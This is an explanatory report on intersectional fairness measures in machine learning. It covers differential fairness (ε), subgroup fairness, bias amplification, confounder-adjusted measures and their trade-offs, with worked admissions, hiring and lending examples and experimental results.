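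Context helps with these choices but doesn't settle them. In the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic, which suggests that "Other" was a meaningful group. Treating it as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but for predicting income, two of the methods did better when the researchers assigned each person in it to the racial group of the most similar individual. Wang and colleagues urge great caution about such reassignment because a program could, for example, put a non-binary person into a gender they do not belong to.

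Wang and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn about Black women from data on Black men and white women. It largely could when predicting public health coverage. When predicting travel time, adding Black women to the training data still improved the results, so their data apparently contained information missing from the other two groups' data. The results were somewhat noisy, and the researchers warn that relying too much on this approach would defeat the purpose of studying intersections.

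They advise choosing the training labels by combining knowledge of the setting with experiments, but evaluating the system on the most specific groups available and showing the uncertainty. This is sensible because merging groups during training can help a small group, whereas merging them during evaluation can only hide its results. Sparse data is an even greater problem when estimating the differential fairness measure ε, which does not weight groups by size.

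### Reasons for including an attribute

None of these techniques determines which attributes belong on the list. Many organisations start with the attributes protected by law. This list is public and known in advance, though it differs between legal systems. It may also not settle whether combinations of attributes are protected, as in *DeGraffenreid*.

For anyone who wants equal outcomes, a history of oppression is a better reason to protect a group, because the intersectional argument for parity depends on oppression having caused the differences between groups. Such a history can justify protecting social class even where the law does not. But people disagree about which histories qualify, and a new system may harm a group for reasons that nobody foresaw.

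An auditor can find badly treated groups by searching the data for disparities, then checking the findings on records not used in the search to guard against chance results. The search can only cover recorded attributes, and it tends to miss small groups. Because of infra-marginality, a gap in outcomes also doesn't show that anyone acted unfairly.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect any sufficiently large group that a limited computation can identify from the available data. These groups need not involve race or sex. One advantage they mention is that this avoids singling out groups by sensitive attributes, which the law sometimes forbids. Gohar and Cheng (2023) warn in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* against letting efficiency decide whom to protect, since a definition that arbitrarily leaves groups out may repeat the gerrymandering it was meant to prevent.

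How strong a reason we need for protecting a group depends on what the protection requires. Making scores accurate for another group takes little effort and rarely harms anyone else, so computability is reason enough to include the group in multicalibration. Parity is harder to justify. People who have missed loan payments are easy to identify, but almost nobody thinks a bank should approve them as often as everyone else. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by defining groups only through protected attributes, so someone must first decide which attributes to protect. For parity, that decision needs a moral argument, and of the four reasons, only a history of oppression provides much of one.

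### What intersectionality theory would select

Crenshaw started with lawsuits that Black women had brought, rather than with a list of every combination of attributes. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues on similar grounds that research on fair AI pays too much attention to intersecting attributes, such as race, gender and disability, when intersecting oppressions, such as racism, sexism and ableism, are more central to the theory. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten, in *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, add that protected attributes force people into fixed categories and ignore how society constructs their identities.

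On this view, an auditor would begin with the institution and its history. At General Motors, the auditor would examine race and sex together from the start, however few Black women worked there. With so few people, the auditor would need to consider hiring policies and workers' testimony as well as rates. This approach could produce a list much shorter than 242 groups, though the theory has no rule for where the list should end. Writers have added to the Combahee River Collective's list of oppressions, and critics ask whether groups must be divided into smaller ones indefinitely.

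The theory would also distinguish between groups that the mathematical definitions treat alike. Subgroup fairness uses the absolute size of a gap, so a bank that approved white men 15 percentage points less often than average would get the same score as one that approved Black women 15 points less often. Under the intersectional argument, the gap would need correcting only where oppression had produced it.

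## How does differential fairness measure equality across combined groups?

Foulds and colleagues designed differential fairness for cases where oppression has produced the gap between groups. Unlike subgroup fairness, it gives a small group the same weight as a large one. It compares how often each combination of groups receives each outcome and expresses the largest disparity as a single number, ε (epsilon). If each outcome is equally common in every combination, ε is zero.

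### From the 80% rule to ε

A decision system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups sᵢ and sⱼ,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(y | sᵢ) / Pr(y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε

Pr(y | sᵢ) is the share of subgroup sᵢ that receives outcome y, and e is about 2.718. Analysts usually want the smallest ε that satisfies this condition. To find it, they divide the highest subgroup rate by the lowest for each outcome, take the natural logarithm, and keep the largest result.

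The 80% rule compares rates in the same way. A selection rate that is 80% of the highest group's rate means that the highest rate is 1.25 times the lower one, and the logarithm of 1.25 is about 0.223. The rule has a single pass mark, whereas ε is a sliding scale:

| ε | Largest ratio between two subgroups' rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.223 | 1.25 |
| 0.693 | 2 |
| 1.099 | 3 |
| 2.303 | 10 |

Differential fairness also covers every outcome, while the 80% rule considers only the favourable one, and this can greatly change the result. The bank in the main lending example approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 1.6. It refused 20% and 50%, a ratio of 2.5, so counting refusals raises its ε from 0.470 to 0.916. In the hiring example that Foulds and colleagues use, the employer hires one group about three times as often as the other but refuses the other group about ten times as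 often, which makes ε 2.337.

A system can therefore pass the 80% rule easily and still have a high ε. Suppose a court releases 99% of one group before trial and 95% of another. The ratio of release rates is 0.96, but the court detains the second group five times as often, and ε is 1.61. For detention, the fivefold difference seems the better guide. If a shop handed out discount vouchers at the same rates, few people would worry about the fivefold difference in refusals. ε has the clear advantage of not depending on which outcome the analyst calls favourable.

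### Admissions to University X

Islam and colleagues work through an example about an imaginary University X, using figures adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments. The table shows how many applicants the university admitted.

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (0.931) | 234 of 270 (0.867) | 315 of 357 (0.882) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (0.730) | 55 of 80 (0.688) | 247 of 343 (0.720) |
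| Both races | 273 of 350 (0.780) | 289 of 350 (0.826) | 562 of 700 (0.803) |

For gender and race together, the highest admission rate is 0.931 and the lowest is 0.688. Their ratio is 1.35, which has a logarithm of 0.303. The refusal rates for the same two subgroups are 0.069 and 0.3125. Their ratio is 4.53, which has a logarithm of 1.511, so ε is 1.511. Refusals also determine ε for each attribute alone:

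| Groups compared | Ratio of admission rates | Logarithm | Ratio of refusal rates | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.06 | 0.057 | 1.26 | 0.233 |
| Race | 1.23 | 0.203 | 2.38 | 0.867 |
| Gender and race | 1.35 | 0.303 | 4.53 | 1.511 |

The university refuses few people, so a gap of 24 percentage points is large compared with its refusal rates and small compared with its admission rates. With two outcomes, the refusal rates determine ε whenever the highest and lowest admission rates add up to more than 100%. At a very selective college, the admission rates would determine it.

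Under the 80% rule, the university would pass a check on gender (a ratio of 0.94) and one on race (0.82), but fail a check on the four combinations of gender and race (0.74).

The figures also show a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The university admits gender A at a higher rate than gender B within each race, but at a lower rate overall. This happens because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates.

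### Why protecting combinations protects single groups

Even with such a reversal, ε for one attribute cannot exceed ε for the combinations. Foulds and colleagues prove this for any number of attributes, and the example of University X can illustrate each step of the proof.

1. Gender A's admission rate is a weighted average of the rates in its two subgroups. Of its 350 applicants, 87 belong to race 1 and 263 to race 2, so the rate is (87/350) × 0.931 + (263/350) × 0.730, or 0.780.
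2. A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. Each gender's rate must therefore lie between 0.688 and 0.931, the lowest and highest rates in any subgroup.
3. The ratio between the two genders' rates therefore cannot exceed the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroup rates.
4. The same is true of refusals and any other outcome, so ε for gender cannot exceed ε for gender and race together.

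The weights don't matter, so Simpson's paradox doesn't undermine the argument. The argument also covers groups that combine only some of the attributes, such as Black women of any age. With five attributes of two values each, an auditor who limits ε across the 32 full combinations also limits it across all 242 groups. But limiting ε for each attribute separately doesn't limit it for the combinations. The classifier that accepted only Black men and white women has an ε of zero for both race and sex, but an infinite ε for the combinations.

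Subgroup fairness lacks this property because dividing people into smaller groups reduces each group's weight. In the COMPAS records, Foulds and colleagues found that the subgroup fairness score fell from 0.066 for gender to 0.060 for race and gender together, while ε rose from 0.93 to 1.32.

### What the guarantees cover

Differential fairness adapts the definition of differential privacy, a standard for analysing data without exposing the people in it. Under that standard, changing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so people risk little by contributing their data when ε is small. Foulds and colleagues keep this limit on the ratio of probabilities but compare two subgroups instead of two databases that differ in one record. Differential privacy requires randomness in the analysis itself, such as added noise, but a fixed rule can be differentially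 fair because the differences between applicants count as randomness.

Differential fairness is what results when designers use Pufferfish, a general privacy framework in which they choose which facts to hide, to hide protected attributes. Once an observer learns someone's outcome, the odds that the person belongs to one subgroup and not another change by at most a factor of e^ε. The bank that approved Black women at two-thirds the rate of the other three subgroups has an ε of 0.405. Its applicants are as likely to be white men as Black women, but an approved applicant is 1.5 times as likely to be a white man as a Black woman. Islam and colleagues suggest that a small ε could prevent later discrimination, for example by someone retaliating against a fairness correction.

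This guarantee limits only what an observer can learn from the outcome. A loan officer who sees an applicant's name, address or face learns much more. Islam and colleagues therefore assume that personal data stay on a secure server and that the lender sees only the decision, which would be unusual for a bank. The guarantee also requires the observer's prior beliefs to fall within a set of plausible distributions that the designers chose in advance.

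The economic guarantee limits how much expected benefit can differ between subgroups. If each outcome y has a value u(y) of zero or more, the expected benefit for subgroup s is the sum of Pr(y | s) × u(y) over all outcomes. Each outcome's probability for one subgroup is at most e^ε times its probability for another, so the same limit applies to the sums. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.099, a lender could approve white men three times as often as white women, giving the men up to three times the expected benefit.

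Islam and colleagues regard these guarantees as a key advantage over other definitions. The guarantees make ε easier to interpret, but the economic guarantee follows directly from the definition and adds no further protection. It also gives a loan the same value whether the borrower repays or defaults, so a bank that picked its group B borrowers at random, as in Hardt's objection, could satisfy it perfectly. Because values can't be negative, the guarantee doesn't cover loans that leave people worse off.

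Both guarantees apply only when the system's output is the final decision. If a judge reads a COMPAS score and then decides about bail, a low ε for the score does not guarantee a low ε for the judge's decisions. Islam and colleagues cite a finding by Green and Chen that people who see a risk score give risk more weight relative to other considerations. An auditor could treat the judge and the software as one system and measure its ε, but a training method could adjust only the software.

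### What small groups gain and what this costs

Foulds and colleagues compare a majority that receives a good outcome 80% of the time with a minority that receives it 10% of the time. The majority's rate is eight times the minority's, so ε is 2.08 whatever the minority's size. The subgroup fairness score falls as the minority shrinks, from 0.175 when it is half the population to 0.063 when it is a tenth and 0.007 when it is a hundredth.

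The General Motors layoffs are a real case of this. The company kept one of its 155 Black women, or 0.6%, and about 76% of its other workers. That ratio is about 118, so ε is at least 4.8, whereas the subgroup fairness score was 0.013. (Comparing every combination separately could only raise ε, by the averaging argument above.)

To measure differential fairness, an auditor needs enough records from every subgroup, because the measure doesn't weight subgroups by size, which would offset the sampling error in small ones. If a subgroup has 100 of 10,000 records, the theoretical margin of error is about ten times as wide as it is for subgroup fairness.

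A few admissions decisions can change ε substantially. At University X, the ε of 1.511 depends on the 6 refusals among 87 applicants of race 1 and gender A. Three more refusals would lower ε to 1.11, and three fewer would raise it to 2.20.

Foulds and colleagues reply that their intended uses involve only about 4 to 32 subgroups, and Islam and colleagues add that enough data are often easy to get in such cases. Their own census data are a counterexample. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* reports that dividing the data by gender leaves 9,216 people in the smallest group, adding nationality leaves 963, and then adding race leaves 5.

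### Estimating ε from few people

If nobody in a subgroup of five receives an outcome that other subgroups do receive, the observed ε is infinite. The simplest remedy is smoothing. The analyst adds a small number α to the count of each outcome before calculating the rates. With two outcomes, the estimated rate becomes

(number receiving the outcome + α) / (number of people + 2α)

If none of a subgroup's five members receive the outcome, α = 1 gives an estimated rate of 14%. If the highest rate in any other subgroup is 30%, this outcome contributes 0.74 to the calculation of ε. With α = 0.1, the estimated rate is 2% and the contribution is 2.75. Smoothing makes the result finite, but for a group this small, the result depends largely on the analyst's choice of α.

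Foulds and colleagues also use soft counts. Many systems estimate a probability and then make a yes-or-no decision, usually by checking whether the probability exceeds 50%. A soft count adds up the probabilities instead of the decisions. If ten people each have a probability of 0.6, the soft count is 6 approvals, although the system would approve all 10. Soft counts make the estimates more stable when nearly everyone receives the same decision.

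However, soft counts can badly misrepresent a system's decisions. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.49 and everyone in another has 0.51, the soft rates are almost equal, but a system with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses the whole first group and approves the whole second group. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, the soft rates differ even though the system approves everyone. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that no constant correction can fix both errors. It recommends passing each probability through a steep curve that turns values clearly above the cut-off into nearly 1 and values clearly below it into nearly 0.

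*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* recommends a more ambitious approach, a hierarchical logistic regression that uses data on larger groups to learn about smaller ones. The model estimates an effect for each attribute value and adds the effects together, so data on women and on Black people both inform its estimate for Black women. The estimate for each combination can depart from that sum if the data justify it. Because the method is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values of ε as well as a best estimate.

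The researchers tested this by estimating ε from 1% of each dataset and comparing the result with estimates from the full data. The table shows the average error in ε for five of the methods.

| Method | Adult census data | COMPAS records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
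| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

An error of 2.11 means that the estimated ratio between two subgroups is off by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model did much better, though plain Bayesian logistic regression beat it on COMPAS. The researchers did not know the true ε, so they substituted the median of all the methods' full-data estimates, which may favour methods that resemble the others. In a separate test with partly artificial data, where they knew the true ε, the hierarchical model and an average of all the models came closest overall.

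Given plenty of data, the hierarchical model can show that a system treats Black women worse than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. But if the data include only five Black women, its estimate will stay close to the sum of those effects, which Crenshaw argued can miss what happens to Black women. The model is still better than raw counts, though it will tend to understate this extra disadvantage when the group is very small.

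### Training a system to lower ε

Foulds and colleagues also train classifiers to keep ε low. Ordinary training adjusts a program's internal weights W to reduce its prediction error, L(W). Their method adds a penalty for unfairness and minimises

L(W) + λ × max(0, ε(W) − ε₁)

The program is penalized only when its ε exceeds a target, ε₁. The target can be zero, which means full parity, or 0.223, which corresponds to the 80% rule. It can also be the ε already present in the data, so that the program does not add to it. The number λ determines how much accuracy is given up for a lower ε. Training makes many small adjustments, but a yes-or-no decision either stays the same or flips, so the method calculates ε from soft counts, which change smoothly.

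For large datasets, programs usually learn from a small random batch of records at a time, and a batch may contain nobody from some subgroups. Islam and colleagues therefore keep running counts for each subgroup and update them a little with every batch.

The first experiments used small neural networks and two standard datasets. On Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, the networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attributes were race, gender and nationality. On COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the protected attributes were race and gender. In 2023, Islam and colleagues added hospital records on about 171,000 patients, protecting age and gender, and 2.3 million US mortgage applications, protecting race, ethnicity and gender. These are the results with a target of zero:

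| Data | ε, ordinary training | ε, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.646 | 0.428 | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.773 | 0.180 | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Hospital | 1.791 | 0.210 | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| Mortgages | 0.673 | 0.240 | 86.3% | 81.9% |

On the hospital data, the largest ratio between subgroups fell from 6 to about 1.2. When Islam and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with somewhat different settings, ε on Adult fell from 1.591 to 0.305 and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. On COMPAS, ε fell from 0.743 to 0.205 and accuracy was almost unchanged. The losses of accuracy were small partly because of how the researchers chose λ in 2023. They picked the fairest program whose accuracy on a separate set of records was at most 5% below the ordinary program's.

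All these values of ε come from soft counts. For the first experiments, Foulds and colleagues also calculated ε from the actual yes-or-no predictions. The improvement held up for COMPAS, where ε fell from 0.897 to 0.207. For Adult, ε fell only from 2.115 to 1.602, so one subgroup still received one of the two predictions about five times as often as another subgroup did. Foulds and colleagues describe the conclusions from the two kinds of count as similar, which overstates the similarity for Adult. The ε values for the hospital and mortgage data could also understate the differences in actual predictions.

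A program's predictions can also worsen more than its accuracy suggests. Most people in the Adult data earned less than $50,000, so a program can miss many high earners and still be right most of the time. The F1 score combines the share of high earners the program finds with the share of its high-earner predictions that are correct. It fell from 0.602 to 0.470.

A program trained to meet a target ε can still exceed it on new records. When Foulds and colleagues trained a program on COMPAS with a target of 0.223, its ε on new records was 0.281 when calculated from predicted probabilities (soft counts) and 0.671 when calculated from actual predictions. Anyone relying on the method to meet the 80% rule would need to check the program's actual decisions.

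Training for differential fairness usually improved subgroup fairness too, but the reverse was much less true. On Adult, a program trained for subgroup fairness had an ε of 1.334 by soft counts. In the 2023 experiments, training for subgroup fairness made the disparities worse for very small groups, as expected, because its penalty gives them very little weight. Protecting only the most marginalised subgroup did not work well either. On the hospital data, training to protect women aged 85 and over lowered ε only from 1.791 to 1.688.

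### Levelling down and other later findings

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, call differential fairness the most commonly used intersectional measure but object that a system can lower its ε, and so score as fairer, by treating people worse. In the extreme case, a bank that refuses every applicant has an ε of zero. The paper compares two programs by the share of deserving people each correctly accepts. The first accepts 50% in its worst-treated subgroup and 60% in its best-treated, while the second accepts 65% and 95%. Every group does better under the second program, but the first has the lower ε, 0.18 against 0.38.

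This is easy to miss when there are many subgroups, because most people belong to neither the best-treated nor the worst-treated one, and overall accuracy barely changes. Maheshwari and colleagues tested several popular fairness methods and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training once they considered the worst-off group's results. Their alternative measure combines the relative gap between groups with the worst-off group's own results, and a weight α sets how much each part counts.

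Their objection is convincing for loans and medical care, where lowering one group's rate helps nobody in another. It is weaker for a fixed number of jobs or college places, since a place that one group loses goes to someone else. The results for Adult, COMPAS, hospitals and mortgages do not show whether levelling down occurred, because ε and overall accuracy do not indicate whether the worst-off group gained or the best-off group lost.

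Gohar and Cheng describe a 2019 extension by Morina and colleagues that applies ε to ratios of error rates, such as the share of creditworthy people a bank refuses, rather than outcome rates. Someone who rejects parity of outcomes could still use this version, although error rates also depend on the groups' risk distributions.

The problem of empty groups remains in newer applications. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six language models multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes, such as which of two people was trying to buy drugs. In 13 of 24 combinations of model, question set and context, ε was unbounded because some subgroup received no favourable answers while another received at least one. On questions about race and gender that gave too little information to answer, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both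 correctly chose "unknown" almost every time. Yet because of a handful of answers, GPT-4o had an unbounded ε, the worst possible score, while Claude Sonnet 4 had an ε of zero, the best. The subgroup fairness score never exceeded 0.03 for any model, but Boufaied and colleagues caution that this is not enough to show that the outcomes were even.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points to newer measures that need less data, such as Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* instead changes what training penalises. It argues that a program trained to remove every observed gap will lose accuracy by correcting gaps that arose by chance in small subgroups. Its measure counts only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. If a subgroup's approval rate is 20 percentage points below everyone else's, with a confidence interval from 5 to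 35 points, the measure counts 5 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 45, it counts nothing. This reasonably avoids correcting for chance, but a subgroup of five people will seldom provide enough evidence for its gap to count, so the smallest groups again lose much of the protection that differential fairness was meant to give them.

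## Can one decision rule satisfy both principles?

The two principles conflict directly in the hiring test from Foulds and colleagues. One group's scores follow a bell curve centred on 10, and the other's follow one centred on 12. With a single cut-off of 10.5, the employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, which makes ε 2.337. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the employer hires 309 from the first and 933 from the second, or 1,242 in all.

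To hire the same total number of people at equal rates, the employer must hire 621 from each group, which means cut-offs of about 9.69 for the lower-scoring group and 11.69 for the other. It would then hire 312 more people from the lower-scoring group and turn away 312 people from the other group who had passed before. It would hire someone from the lower-scoring group who scored 10 but reject someone from the other group who scored 11. With these bell curves, equal pass rates always require cut-offs two points apart, unless the employer hires everyone or no one.

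Settling for the 80% rule hardly helps. An employer who wanted to hire 1,242 people and barely satisfy the rule would need cut-offs of about 9.87 and 11.50, which are still 1.6 points apart. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves more generally that, for several common measures of disparity, the most accurate rule that keeps the disparity below a given limit uses a separate threshold for each group.

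The employer could split the difference by setting the cut-offs one point apart, at 10.15 and 11.15. That would pass 44% of one group and 80% of the other, so neither the thresholds nor the outcomes would be equal. A one-point gap would make sense if disadvantage had lowered the first group's scores by one point, but without evidence for that figure, the choice is arbitrary. Researchers have looked for compromises with a better justification.

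### Counting only the disparity that a system adds

Islam and colleagues propose measuring bias amplification as ε₂ − ε₁, where ε₁ describes the outcomes in the data and ε₂ the system's output. Under this measure, a system is at fault only if it makes the existing disparity worse. They call the measure more conservative and "in line with the principle of infra-marginality" because it treats disparities already in the data as legitimate.

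The two principles can conflict. Suppose everyone in one group has a 60% chance of doing a job well and everyone in another has a 40% chance. In the records, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second succeed, so ε₁ is ln 1.5, or 0.405. An employer who hires anyone with at least a 50% chance will hire everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. This rule applies a single threshold to accurate estimates, as the infra-marginality principle requires, but it makes ε₂ infinite. The employer could avoid adding any disparity by using lotteries to hire 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, but it would then reject some people with a 60% chance of success while hiring others with a 40% chance.

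The conflict also arises in less extreme cases. In the report's main lending example, 13% of group A and 23% of group B would default, which gives an ε₁ of 0.571. The bank's single threshold produces an ε₂ of 0.916, so the bank amplifies the disparity by about 0.35 even though it treats equally risky people alike. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a company whose managers used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A program that knows only applicants' gender, and hires anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%, would hire every man and no women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

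The employer amplifies the disparity because it is uncertain about individuals. If it knew exactly who would succeed, it would hire 60% of one group and 40% of the other and add nothing to the disparity. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) similarly proves that amplification, under a related measure, cannot exceed the average prediction error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible predictor sometimes cannot avoid amplification, because the data contain too little information about each person.

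Bias amplification can also fail to detect a double standard. Suppose half of one group has a 90% chance of success and the other half 30%, while in another group the chances are 60% and 20%. The averages are again 60% and 40%, but a threshold of 50% now passes half of each group. If the employer rejected a fifth of the qualified people in the second group out of prejudice, it would hire 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its ε₂ would be 0.223, which the measure would count as an improvement on the 0.405 in the data. A system that reversed the gap, hiring 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, would have zero bias amplification, because ε doesn't depend on which group is ahead.

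The measure is also limited by the quality of the records. The admissions program at St George's imitated a prejudiced panel, so it might have added little to the disparity in the panel's past decisions, but supporters of either principle would still have condemned it.

### What the experiments on amplification measured

Islam and colleagues trained neural networks with the data's own ε as the target, so training penalised only disparity beyond what was already in the data. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. A negative figure means the disparity was smaller than in the data.

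| Data | Added ε, ordinary training | Added ε, trained not to amplify | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, trained not to amplify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.211 | −0.186 | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| COMPAS | 0.205 | −0.230 | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| Hospital | 0.331 | −0.698 | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Mortgages | 0.012 | −0.244 | 86.3% | 84.8% |

These seemingly encouraging results come from soft counts, which average predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its real rate. Soft counts would therefore show no amplification even for the employer who hired everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Amplification measured this way mostly indicates that the scores are too high or too low for some group, an error that supporters of a single threshold would also want to correct.

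The conflict between the principles appears when researchers count decisions. In the earlier experiments by Foulds and colleagues, an ordinary program added 0.351 to ε on the COMPAS records. A program trained not to amplify the disparity reduced ε by 0.130 when measured with soft counts, but its actual predictions still added 0.338.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reached a different result for COMPAS's own scores. It used another measure, compared only two racial groups, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. It also found large racial gaps in false positive rates, and warned against treating a lack of amplification as evidence that a risk tool is fair.

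Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to decide whether a cut-off may widen a gap. They build on business necessity, the legal idea that an employer may use a factor that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Under what they call weak business necessity, decisions may reflect real differences in the outcome, but the cut-off may not widen them. Strong business necessity also allows the cut-off to widen those differences. A defender of the single threshold needs the strong version, since the weak one would forbid the employer in the 60% and 40% example from using its cut-off.

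### How much of the gap is real?

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, offer a more general test. They separate what a decision-maker cares about, such as whether a defendant commits another crime, from what is recorded, such as whether police arrest him again. α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the recorded gap between groups that reflects a real difference. The gap in decisions may be at most α times the recorded gap.

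If α is 0, the groups are really equal and the test requires parity, while an α of 1 rules out only amplification. If the recorded success rates are 60% and 40% and α is 0.5, an employer's hiring rates for the two groups could differ by up to 10 percentage points.

Setting α too low can reduce accuracy. If the whole 20-point gap is real but the employer requires parity, its average accuracy across the two groups cannot exceed 90%, even with perfect knowledge of every applicant. If α is too high, the employer's decisions can pass the test while exaggerating the real difference between the groups.

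This is the clearest of the compromises because it makes people state what they believe about the data, but it doesn't reconcile the two principles. Even if someone thinks the records are perfect, and so sets α to 1, a single threshold can fail the test, as it did with 60% and 40%. Yeom and Tschantz recommend using their test as a diagnostic and investigating when a system fails it. They deliberately offer no method for forcing a system to pass, because they think that would treat the symptom and not the cause.

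### Comparing people within departments

Another approach is to excuse a gap that a legitimate factor explains, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. Islam and colleagues call their version differential fairness with confounders, where a confounder is a factor related to both group and outcome. An auditor calculates ε separately within each department and keeps the largest result.

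Islam and colleagues present a theorem that this also protects people across the university as a whole. If ε is no more than some value in every department, they claim, it is no more than that value overall, "even in the case of a Simpson's reversal". The theorem is false. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two departments, and neither department favours men or women:

| Department | Admission rate | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
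|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective | 80% | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| More selective | 20% | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Both | | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 260 |

The university admits 74% of men and 26% of women, a ratio of 2.85, so its overall ε is 1.046. By the theorem it should be zero, because ε is zero within each department.

The proof goes wrong when it simplifies the ratio of the overall admission rates. Written out, the ratio for this university is

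(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.74 / 0.26

The proof divides every term, above and below the line, by the women's admission rate in the relevant department. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number leaves it unchanged, but this rate is 0.8 in one department and 0.2 in the other. The result is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1

and the disparity has vanished. The proof in Foulds and colleagues contains the same step.

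The theorem would hold if men and women applied to the departments in the same proportions, but then the choice of department could not explain a gap. A correct general version must allow for differences in where people apply. If ε is the limit within each department, and no department's share of one group's applications is more than e^δ times its share of another's, the overall value can be as large as ε + δ. Here men are nine times as likely as women to choose the less selective department, so the correct limit on the overall ratio is 9, and the actual ratio of 2.85 is within it.

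The error doesn't affect the earlier proof that protecting Black women and other combined groups also protects women as a whole. That proof relies on comparing every subgroup with every other, whereas the measure with confounders never compares applicants across departments.

Without the theorem, the economic and privacy guarantees of differential fairness no longer extend to the university as a whole. At the invented university, an observer who learns only that someone was admitted can infer that the person is 2.85 times as likely to be a man as a woman. Yet Islam and colleagues introduced the measure because a gap like Berkeley's may be legitimate even when each department treats men and women equally. The measure could not have served that purpose if the theorem were true, because equal treatment within departments would then rule out such a gap.

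Berkeley also wouldn't necessarily look fair by this measure. It uses the worst result from any department, regardless of which sex that department favoured, and a department with few applicants can have a large gap by chance. If the two races in the University X admissions figures were departments instead, the university would admit gender A more often in each department but gender B more often overall. Its ε would be 0.659 within departments and only 0.233 overall.

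How the measure balances the two principles depends entirely on which factors count as legitimate. In the hiring test, ε is 2.337 if the employer accepts no such factor, but zero if it accepts the test score, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. Comparing people with the same level of merit follows the infra-marginality principle, while comparing whole groups follows parity. The choice of a department, a test score or no confounder therefore settles the dispute before anyone calculates ε. If department explains only part of the differences in merit, the conflict remains within each department, where a single threshold may still produce unequal rates between groups.

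### Letting stakeholders weigh the measures

Rahman and colleagues let people with different values assign their own weights to eight measures of fairness, rather than looking for a single correct compromise. They then train a program on the weighted mixture. Each measure is a ratio between the average predictions for a disadvantaged and an advantaged group, with 1 meaning equality.

The eight versions come from three choices. An analyst can compare matched individuals or groups, can take an infra-marginal or an intersectional view, and can include everyone or only people who actually had the outcome, such as defendants who did reoffend. The infra-marginal measures compare people with similar merit, which the researchers estimate from features they consider relatively fair. For individuals, the procedure has four steps:

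1. The researchers choose a "fair" feature, such as a defendant's number of prior offences.
2. A simple model predicts the outcome from that feature alone, giving each person a "fair-risk score".
3. The researchers pair each member of the smaller group with the member of the larger group whose score is closest.
4. They divide the main program's prediction for one member of each pair by its prediction for the other, then average these ratios over all the pairs.

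A controversy over the Apple Card inspired this method. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his credit limit was ten times his wife's, although their finances were similar. The intersectional measure for individuals evens out the groups' average scores before matching people, so in the hiring test it would compare someone from one group who scored 10 with someone from the other who scored 12.

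The matching loosely follows the infra-marginality principle. A single threshold treats people alike if their overall risk is the same, but two defendants with the same number of prior offences can have very different risks if one is 19 and the other 60. An accurate program would give them different scores, and the measure could count the difference as unfair. Averaging also lets errors cancel out, since a ratio of 0.5 in one pair and 1.5 in another would average to a perfect 1.

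Rahman and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table shows the results of ordinary training, with the range of ratios across measures.

| Data | Groups compared | "Fair" feature | Accuracy | Ratios, everyone | Ratios, people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | Education | 84.9% | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | Prior offences | 96.6% | 0.55–0.64 | 0.70–0.73 |
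| MEPS (medical use) | Race | Physical health score | 86.6% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |
| German Credit | Age | Credit history | About 80% | 0.57–0.71 | 0.60–0.73 |

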